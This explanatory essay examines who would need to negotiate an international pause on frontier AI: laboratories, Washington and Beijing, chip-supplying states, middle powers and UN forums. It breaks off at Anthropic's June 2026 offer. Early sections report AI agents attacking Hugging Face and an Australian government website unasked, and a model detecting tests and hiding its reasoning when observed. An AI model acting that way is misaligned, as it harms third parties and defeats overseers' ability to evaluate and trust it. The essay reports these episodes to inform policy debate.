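# Negotiating an international pause on frontier AI: who must be at the table and what each party brings

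## What a frontier AI pause is and where the proposal stands

A pause on frontier AI would be a temporary stop to training or developing AI systems beyond a stated limit, with a stated condition for resuming. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies, known in the field as laboratories, do that work. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

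The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 and returned to the news in the second half of 2026. Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the new concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself have to slow down.

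The dispute over a pause is about the next models, because existing products would keep running. Luisa Rodriguez, host of the podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

### How laboratories make a frontier model

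Training a large model takes specialised chips, and very few firms can make them or the machines used to produce them. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group that favours a pause, traces the supply chain back to one Dutch firm, ASML, which is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines and depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. The finished chips go into data centres, where many thousands run together.

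Pre-training comes next. The training program runs the model through an enormous body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably needed four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Fithian is an outsider who advocates a pause, but even a much smaller run would be an industrial operation that is hard to pass off as something else. Engineers usually measure the size of a run by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP.

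After pre-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. They also test it for usefulness and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. These tests have become less informative. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

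Before releasing a new model, a laboratory can use it internally to write code and run experiments for the next one. Using AI to build more capable AI is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers.

Work could stop at any of these stages, and the choice matters a good deal for an agreement:

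- **Chips.** Governments could halt production of the processors that training needs.
- **Pre-training.** A laboratory could put off the main training run. Anthropic has done so with its next model, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported, and will not start before January 2027. Its smaller research runs continue.
- **Testing.** A regulator could hold back any model that fails a safety test.
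- **Internal use.** A laboratory could keep a finished model away from research on its successor. Anthropic is trying this for 14 days after training each new model, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.
- **Release.** A company could finish a model and decline to sell it.

A stop at the release stage protects the public from misuse of the product, but the model already exists, so thieves could copy it and the company could keep using it to build the next one. A stop at the chip stage prevents all of this but also blocks much harmless work. Outsiders can observe chip factories and data centres, which are large and leave records, whereas test results and compliance with rules about internal use are visible mainly to the laboratory. A stop that targets only dangerous models therefore tends to require more trust in the company that builds them.

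### Pause, pacing, cap and ban

Four proposals often share the label "slowing down AI".

The most complete current pause proposal is the "hardwired" plan, which Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty other researchers published in October 2026. Training of new frontier models would stop for perhaps ten years. Factories would switch to making chips that can run approved models (inference) but are of no practical use for training new ones. Older chips would be supervised until they left service.

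Amodei argues for pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

A compute cap is a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a single model. In the version that 80,000 Hours describes, the ceiling rises slowly over the years. A cap's weakness is that engineers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. Early in 2025, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the compute. A cap comes close to a pause if it is set at or below the level of today's largest training runs, but it only limits the pace of development if it is set well above them.

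A superintelligence ban is a lasting prohibition on AI that far exceeds human abilities. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, gathered signatures for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. Because this ban could in principle end, it is not perfectly distinct from a pause. The main difference is that work is expected to resume after a pause, whereas under a ban it would resume only if someone made the case for it.

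People who sound alike in the news therefore want different things. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph asks the industry to slow down. Yet he also wants the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The two positions are consistent if the power applies only to individual models that have become too powerful to contain. They would be harder to reconcile if every leading company reached that point at about the same time, because the separate halts would then amount to a pause.

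In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards before each new level. They also call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported a more modest request from July, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Washington for the tools to slow AI if that became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the standard of caution that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate". A count of people who favour a slowdown would include all of them, but it would be a poor guide to what any of them would sign.

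### The 2023 open letter

The first widely known call for a pause was an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, but the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. In Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that they were not asking for an end to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

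No laboratory stopped training in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own laboratory, xAI, in July 2023. OpenAI later trained several generations of more powerful models, up to GPT-6 Astra.

Amodei now argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could have learned little from that year's models about how dangerous behaviour arises. Those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

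The argument is reasonable about laboratory science but weaker as a judgement on the whole proposal, because research on models was only one use for the six months. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments could have used it to work out how to inspect a data centre. Both tasks are still unfinished. They were possible with weak models, though six months may not have been enough to make real progress on them.

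### Why a pause by one party leads to negotiation

If a laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for six weeks while the rival carries on, it loses half its lead. Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" for roughly this reason, saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A unilateral pause may also add little safety, since the rival will build a similar model anyway, perhaps with less care.

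Rodriguez adds that pausing alone is likely to set a company back further in the future than it would now. At present, a month's pause gives competitors about a month of progress. If AI could do all of a competitor's research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the same pause might give that competitor several months of progress. Rodriguez concedes that nobody knows whether automated research would speed up progress this much. But if it would, the longer companies wait for a better moment to agree on a joint pause, the more ground each would lose by pausing alone.

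Laboratories sometimes pause development on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". But these pauses have lasted only weeks. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Competition law makes it hard for the companies to stop together, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination will need government support. A national law would solve that problem inside one country but leave foreign laboratories free to continue, so states would have to coordinate too. Fithian and Holliday assume in their plan that the United States and China would each want to pause only if each could verify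 that the other was doing so.

Holliday thinks that the United States could pause alone for a period and that this might interest China in joining. Fithian claims that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If so, a short American pause would set the United States back less than opponents of a pause fear. Neither point is enough to support a ten-year pause. Over that long a period, what each party does will depend on what it can be sure the others are doing, so the parties have to agree on who stops, at what limit, for how long, and how each will know that the others have stopped.

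### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to a pause on frontier AI, and none is publicly negotiating one. Anthropic has delayed a training run, and both it and OpenAI have asked for common limits on the most capable systems. The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed on a communication channel and a further round in November, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, though TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government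 has explained how anyone would monitor this. The companies behind a White House accord on AI met US officials on 3 December and accepted dates for hiring outside auditors and setting internal controls, the last of them 31 January 2027, but none for limiting training, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

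Every attempt to get further faces three difficulties. One is that the laboratories hold most of the evidence. They know what their models can do, how training is going and what has gone wrong, and outsiders can check little of it without their consent. Each company also sets its own danger thresholds and evaluates its own models. The laboratories lack some information about one another too. OpenAI complains that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors work to comparable standards.

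Another is the rivalry between the United States and China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump as treating AI leadership as a contest with China and rejecting calls to slow down. In November, the month of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

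Lastly, very few people have a say in the matter. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a figure cited by 80,000 Hours, but holding that opinion doesn't give them a part in negotiations, and people outside the two leading countries have even less say. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people would deliberate on the pace of AI independently of the laboratories and national governments.

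## Deciding which states and firms must take part, and in what forum

The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI work, so an agreement between them would cover most of what a pause would have to stop. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, reports that the two countries have around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and produced 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from everywhere else.

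It would also exclude most of the people affected by the results. Australia has no leading laboratory, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that one of OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government website in June 2026 and accessed files that were not public. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports his remarks. Whether such a country should help write the rules depends on what participation in the negotiations is meant to achieve.

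### Four tests for a seat

A party might deserve a seat for any of four reasons:

1. It can build frontier AI.
2. It can stop others from building it.
3. It can wreck the agreement by staying out.
4. It bears the consequences.

Building, stopping and wrecking are forms of power, and an agreement that leaves out a party with enough power will probably fail. Including those who bear the consequences is a matter of fairness. Everyone bears them to some degree, so a negotiator who used this test alone would have to invite every state in the world and would have little idea whom to call first. The second column of the table therefore shows only what kind of power each party has.

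| Party | Power | What it brings | What it wants | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratories | Build, wreck | The most capable models and most of the evidence about them | Limits that also bind their rivals | Test results, access to models, expert staff |
| Chinese developers | Build, wreck | Models close to the American frontier, many of them free to download | More computing power and a wide market for open models | Test results, restraint in publishing new models |
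| Washington | Stop, wreck | Legal authority over the leading laboratories and over chip exports | To stay ahead of China, with no global regulator | Enforcement at home, export licences |
| Beijing | Stop, wreck | Authority over Chinese developers | A larger say in global rules, and room for development | Enforcement at home, access for inspectors, rare earths |
| Chip and cloud firms | Stop, wreck | Knowledge of who buys chips and who rents computing time | Continued sales | Chips, computing time, customer records |
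| The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Stop, wreck | Control over machines, chips and memory that few others can make | Markets for their firms, and less pressure from larger powers | Export licences, shipping records |
| EU and UK | Build (behind the leaders), stop in part | A large market, regulators and skilled evaluators | Secure access to frontier models, and common safety standards | Market access, expertise |
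| States without laboratories | Wreck, if they host data centres | Wide acceptance, and a refusal to shelter developers who evade the rules | A share of the benefits and a voice | Recognition of the rules, sites for data centres |
| The public | None directly | Consent | Safety, and a say in the pace | Votes, custom, political support |

Governments and laboratories should be listed separately because neither can do the other's part. The US government could order OpenAI to stop a training run, but OpenAI knows far more about what the half-trained model can do. A laboratory's refusal to take part matters a great deal until its government is willing to use its authority. If the US government signed and enforced a pause, an American laboratory could lobby against the terms but could not simply stay out. Negotiators would then need the laboratory more for its knowledge than for its consent.

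The public has the weakest position in the table. Voters can punish a government that signs a bad agreement, but only in countries with competitive elections and only afterwards. A citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore proposes could give the public an earlier say.

### Why chip-supplying states have leverage

Making an advanced AI chip depends on firms in several countries. The design usually comes from the United States. *As the West mulls slowing AI down* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the US firm Nvidia designs roughly 90% of the specialised graphics processors used for AI worldwide. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading designs. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories need. To print the finest patterns, the factories depend on machines from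 ASML in the Netherlands.

Several of these steps have only one or a few suppliers, so a government that refuses an export licence at one of them can hold up the finished chip even if every other country is willing to sell. The Netherlands can therefore affect who trains a frontier model without having a leading laboratory of its own.

Washington's restrictions on China are a useful precedent because the United States could not cut off China's supply of chip-making equipment alone, despite having the strongest overall position in the industry. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making technology without waiting for its allies. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". Without similar Dutch and Japanese controls, Chinese factories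 could have bought comparable equipment from firms in those countries. In January 2023 Biden met the two countries' prime ministers separately to press for tighter controls, as Fortune (2023) reported.

In a pause, the supplying states could refuse chips and machines to anyone outside the agreement and report where new chips go. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with a tracking system that relies on there being so few suppliers. This allows inspectors to follow new chips from the factory and make smuggling difficult.

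Cutting off supply works slowly because chips already in data centres keep running after deliveries stop. An export ban would do little to enforce a six-month pause, but much more to enforce a ten-year one. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies look for existing chips through means such as power consumption records, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips.

The supplying states also have limited independence. In December 2025 the United States brought Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, the UK and Israel into Pax Silica, the partnership it leads on the AI supply chain (Fortune, 2025). The Netherlands joined in June 2026, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) observes that members may be exchanging exposure to Beijing for more oversight from Washington, and even coercion if they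 don't apply certain controls. Dutch officials have reservations about the MATCH Act, American legislation on chip restrictions, but it is not clear that they can do much about it. The Dutch therefore have considerable leverage over a Chinese developer but much less over an American one. An agreement that binds both great powers would need supplying states that could withhold chips from either, but at present these states are closely tied to the United States.

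Taiwan makes the chips that matter most, but Beijing regards it as part of China and would not sign a treaty beside it as a state. BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* lists Taiwan only as a special guest at some Pax Silica discussions, even though China does not belong to that group. Taiwan could take part without being treated as a state. It already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and TSMC could open its shipping records to inspectors as a company. Negotiators would have to settle Taiwan's role early, because a chip-tracking system without it would miss most of the chips.

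China has its own leverage further up the supply chain. According to Fortune, it accounts for 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, which chipmaking and other industries need, and Beijing has already restricted exports in response to American chip controls. China is also working to replace what it cannot buy. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* concludes from China's experience that the bottleneck in chip equipment is severe, but that sustained investment can provide a way around it. If so, the states that supply this equipment have more to offer a pause now than they will in ten years.

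### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The quickest forum, at least in theory, is a deal between the United States and China that other states join later. The most developed version is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their halt could last for decades, so it is closer to a superintelligence ban than to a short pause, but the question of who must sign is much the same.

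An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI, and the chip suppliers fit that description well. As many other countries as possible would join the treaty without a seat on the council.

Keeping the council small makes it easier to update the rules, which will soon become outdated. As engineers get more out of the same compute, a training limit that looks safe one year may be too loose the next. Two governments can agree on a new limit faster than two hundred can. There are also only two vetoes, although either government could end the whole arrangement by leaving.

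Scher and colleagues think a pause must extend beyond the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The second estimate is plausible because little supercomputing capacity lies outside the two countries, but it may be too long because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and adapt. Hajdari reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, on the measure in Stanford University's AI Index. A third country that wanted to continue could therefore start close to the frontier, though it would still need many chips to move beyond it.

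A longer pause needs more parties. The United States and China might manage a pause of six months or a year on their own. For a ten-year pause, they would also need the chip suppliers, the cloud firms and any country with enough electricity to host a large data centre.

Scher and colleagues expect most of those countries to join because of American and Chinese influence and because they will come to understand the risks better. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction those that refused. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed.

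Leaving out the rest of the world is hardest to defend when a government that had no part in setting the limit could face an attack on its territory for exceeding it. Expecting other states to join once they understand the danger also assumes that they refuse mainly out of ignorance. A government could agree fully about the risk and still object to the terms. A pause at today's frontier would leave the United States and China with the best models and forbid everyone else to catch up, unless the agreement gave others a share in what the two already have. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about a similar division in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

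UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Some leaders from poorer countries had been blunter at the Security Council in September 2025. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*, and Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules. This also matters for enforcement, since a state with no AI rules and no inspectors could not police a pause even if it wanted to.

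This shows that the first text should include a way for other countries to join, though not that two hundred governments should draft it. The two powers could set out in that text what a country must do to join, what it receives in return and when it gains a say over changes to the limit. They could also consult the chip suppliers before signing, because the agreement depends on those suppliers from the first day.

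### Coalitions of middle powers

If Washington and Beijing will not begin negotiations, other states could. Diplomats use the term "middle powers" for countries such as Canada, Germany, South Korea and Brazil, which have some influence but cannot match the largest states. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission. The appeal asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators, and asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

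The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). For a pause, the institution's power to convene states would be the useful part. A scheduled annual meeting might come months too late, but a body that met as soon as a model crossed an agreed threshold could discuss a halt while there was still development to stop.

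So far the institution is only a suggestion. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch, and the Netherlands was the only one of the four main chip-supplying states to sign. More than thirty leaders had endorsed the appeal by late October, but a coalition that hopes to restrain frontier AI needs Japan and South Korea more than another ten countries without chip industries.

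Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls Britain's absence from the appeal noticeable, but adds that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his speech to the UN General Assembly to commit the UK to leading on a global agreement. Britain could pursue this through the G20, the group of the largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so the British government could present a text to them there.

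Most published plans for a coalition of middle powers have goals other than a pause, and some would make a pause harder. ECFR wants the EU to start a "club" that would pool money and research to develop frontier AI, which, if it succeeded, would add another developer to restrain. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, written from an Indian point of view, recommends small alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that could threaten to switch to open models or European chip designs if Washington restricted access. Such a threat might win better terms from a supplier, but it would not slow the supplier down. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against building frontier models because catching up with the United States would be very hard. It suggests that they keep their leverage through physical industry, including semiconductors.

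Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr come closest to a plan for restraint. In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members let a laboratory sell in their combined markets only if it tests its models before deployment and submits to independent audits. The coalition would agree on red lines for frontier development before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

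A laboratory that wanted to keep hundreds of millions of customers would have a reason to comply. But a rule about products, like any restriction that applies only at release, would let the laboratory keep using an unsold model for its own research. To support a pause, the coalition would have to make market access depend on the company's conduct, so that a laboratory that exceeded the training limit anywhere could not sell its older models either. That is a much bigger step, and enforcing it would immediately cut off customers in the coalition from models they already use.

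Smaller countries that shut out an American laboratory's models might suffer more than the laboratory would. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Hajdari cites a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in July to counter European arguments for "AI sovereignty" and to describe building rival systems from the ground up as a waste of resources. A government that relies on American models for its cyber defences would think hard before excluding them.

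Vetoes can block small groups too. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, coordinate their export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and decide by consensus. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, judges the arrangement largely ineffective for emerging technologies because adversarial members obstruct it and the process is too cumbersome. An AI coalition could avoid vetoes by requiring only a qualified majority. It could also delay its trade measures until enough economies had joined, so that the first members did not bear the cost alone.

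Middle powers alone probably cannot impose a pause on the United States or China, but they could prepare one by setting up shared testing centres and agreeing on a common definition of a serious incident and a list of thresholds. All of these would take time to produce, and a deal between the two countries would need them within weeks.

### The United Nations and China's new organisation

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, so an agreement made there would have the widest legitimacy, but it would also face the most vetoes. The Security Council is the UN body that can bind all member states, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block its decisions.

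France brought frontier AI to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, while it held the council's presidency. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the main aim was to draw attention to the danger of AI losing control in ways that affect international security, which falls within the council's mandate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the members.

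*UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, while Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems that let states assess frontier models. These requests were rather modest and did not include a pause, but inspectors of a pause would need most of what the speakers described.

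Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he said the "biggest risk" was unequal access to powerful AI, including between a few countries and the rest of the world, and he recommended open models as a remedy. Many states without laboratories are likely to find this attractive, but open models are hard to combine with a pause because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

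The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed "a global regulatory scheme" and urged states to build up their own expertise. He said the rapid progress of frontier AI must not become a reason to press the pause button, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) of China's state news agency in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation with equal weight on development and security. With the United States opposed to a pause and Russia insisting on national control, the council could not have ordered one that week. Britain and France favour international rules, but their votes cannot override a veto.

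The council had already met on the risks of AI, first in 2023 and again in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. It held another debate in September 2025.

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has made more progress by asking states for less. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to gather evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give all member states a place to discuss it, but neither body can order a laboratory to stop. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 and warned that current safeguards are "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, from the Future of Life Institute. The UN took about three years to get from a temporary group of expert advisers, which Guterres set up in 2023, to the first short publication of a permanent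 panel.

The panel could still be useful in a pause. If Washington announced that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, Beijing would suspect a trick, and Washington would be equally suspicious of such an announcement from Beijing. Both governments could more easily act on a finding from scientists they had accepted in advance, provided that the laboratories gave the panel material to examine.

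Critics doubt that any worldwide process can move fast enough. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch said of the Nordic appeal that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on undisturbed. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would rather the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions for offenders. Such enforcement might well make the laboratories more careful, but it would not reach Chinese developers who stay out of Western markets. It could therefore support an international agreement but not replace one.

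China has meanwhile founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the body in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, Britain and the EU are not members. The agreement commits the organisation to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and to orderly development, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). President Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

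One year from proposal to signature is fast for an intergovernmental body, and the modest obligations probably helped. Hajdari reports that China is staffing the organisation from its own ministries, which will make it hard to present as neutral. The United States would be very unlikely to negotiate a pause there. But an American-led coalition would struggle to persuade many of the organisation's members. If China accepted a pause, it could use the organisation to bring them in, offering training and access to approved models in return. Members also need not choose one side. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement in July and endorsed the Nordic appeal in September.

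These forums could therefore take on different tasks. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the limit, since nobody else can make either of them keep to it. The chip-supplying states and other middle powers could prepare the tests and control the hardware. The UN could supply evidence that neither government produced, and give states outside the first agreement a place to object to it and eventually join. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the two governments least willing to start, and preparation elsewhere would not force them to.

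### How firms can take part

Only states and international organisations can normally sign a treaty. A laboratory can sign a parallel set of commitments, attend the talks as an observer, or lend experts to a government's delegation. Companies have signed commitments on a large scale twice, both in 2024.

In May of that year, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the commitments encouraged companies to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only one Chinese developer of frontier models, Zhipu.ai, signed.

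In December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Some of the wording matched the Seoul text. The signatories promised to search their models for severe threats, to be open about capabilities and limits, and to organise themselves for security. Their commitments said more than the Seoul text about data security and open-source models, but left out the red lines, which would have been the most useful part for a pause. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen the red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for the industry.

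The two sets of commitments also differed in their ties to government. In Seoul, companies made promises at a summit organised by two governments that were foreign to most of them. The Chinese text came from a think tank under the industry ministry and an industry alliance that the ministry guides. Earlier recommendations from the same alliance had become the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company's voluntary promise may therefore become the basis for regulation, while an American company's may remain only company policy.

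Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul text at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and that the companies could build "temporary scaffolding" until governments agreed on something permanent. That did not happen on a scale that would support a pause. In September 2025, WSOC-TV reported that the summits in Britain, South Korea and France had produced only non-binding pledges. The leading Western signatories have published safety frameworks, but OpenAI's did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who signed the Nordic appeal asked for much of what the companies had promised in Seoul, but as mandatory testing.

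Little public evidence shows whether the Chinese signatories kept their commitments. Hajdari writes that Chinese models must pass government reviews before release, though the rules do not cover later changes. Industry observers told her that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have focused on capability.

Both episodes suggest that companies will sign a text quickly if it leaves them to judge their own compliance. A treaty would therefore have to place the duty to stop on states. Company commitments would still be a useful supplement, because they could take effect before the treaty is ratified and cover details that diplomats would rather leave out of it.

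Company leaders can take part as observers, giving governments facts and warnings without voting on the result. Altman, Amodei and Delangue had this role at the Security Council. The arrangement takes little effort and lets smaller states hear from the laboratories directly, but a ten-minute speech is a poor way to convey what happened in a training run. Guterres has offered a better route by inviting experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the UN's scientific panel, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

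Advisers to a delegation would have the most influence. An engineer from a laboratory can tell a diplomat whether a proposed limit would stop the next training run or only delay it by a month. But the engineer also knows which limit would hurt a competitor more, and could favor it for that reason. A delegation could reduce this risk by taking advisers from several rival laboratories, adding specialists with no stake in any of them, and publishing who advised on what.

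Such rules would have to work for both sides. Laboratory chiefs already have informal access in Washington. Several technology executives, including Altman, dined at the White House with Trump and Xi in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Chinese firms have even closer ties to their government. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and ministries guide the industry's associations. An American delegation that disclosed its company advisers would reasonably ask the Chinese delegation to do the same.

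## Turning the laboratories' conditional offers into commitments

Several leading American laboratories have said that they would slow down or accept limits if their rivals did the same. These statements give negotiators a starting point. But a company that makes such an offer usually decides for itself whether its conditions have been met, so it can back out without breaking its word.

### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

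The most explicit offer is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's institute. Anthropic published it on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American.

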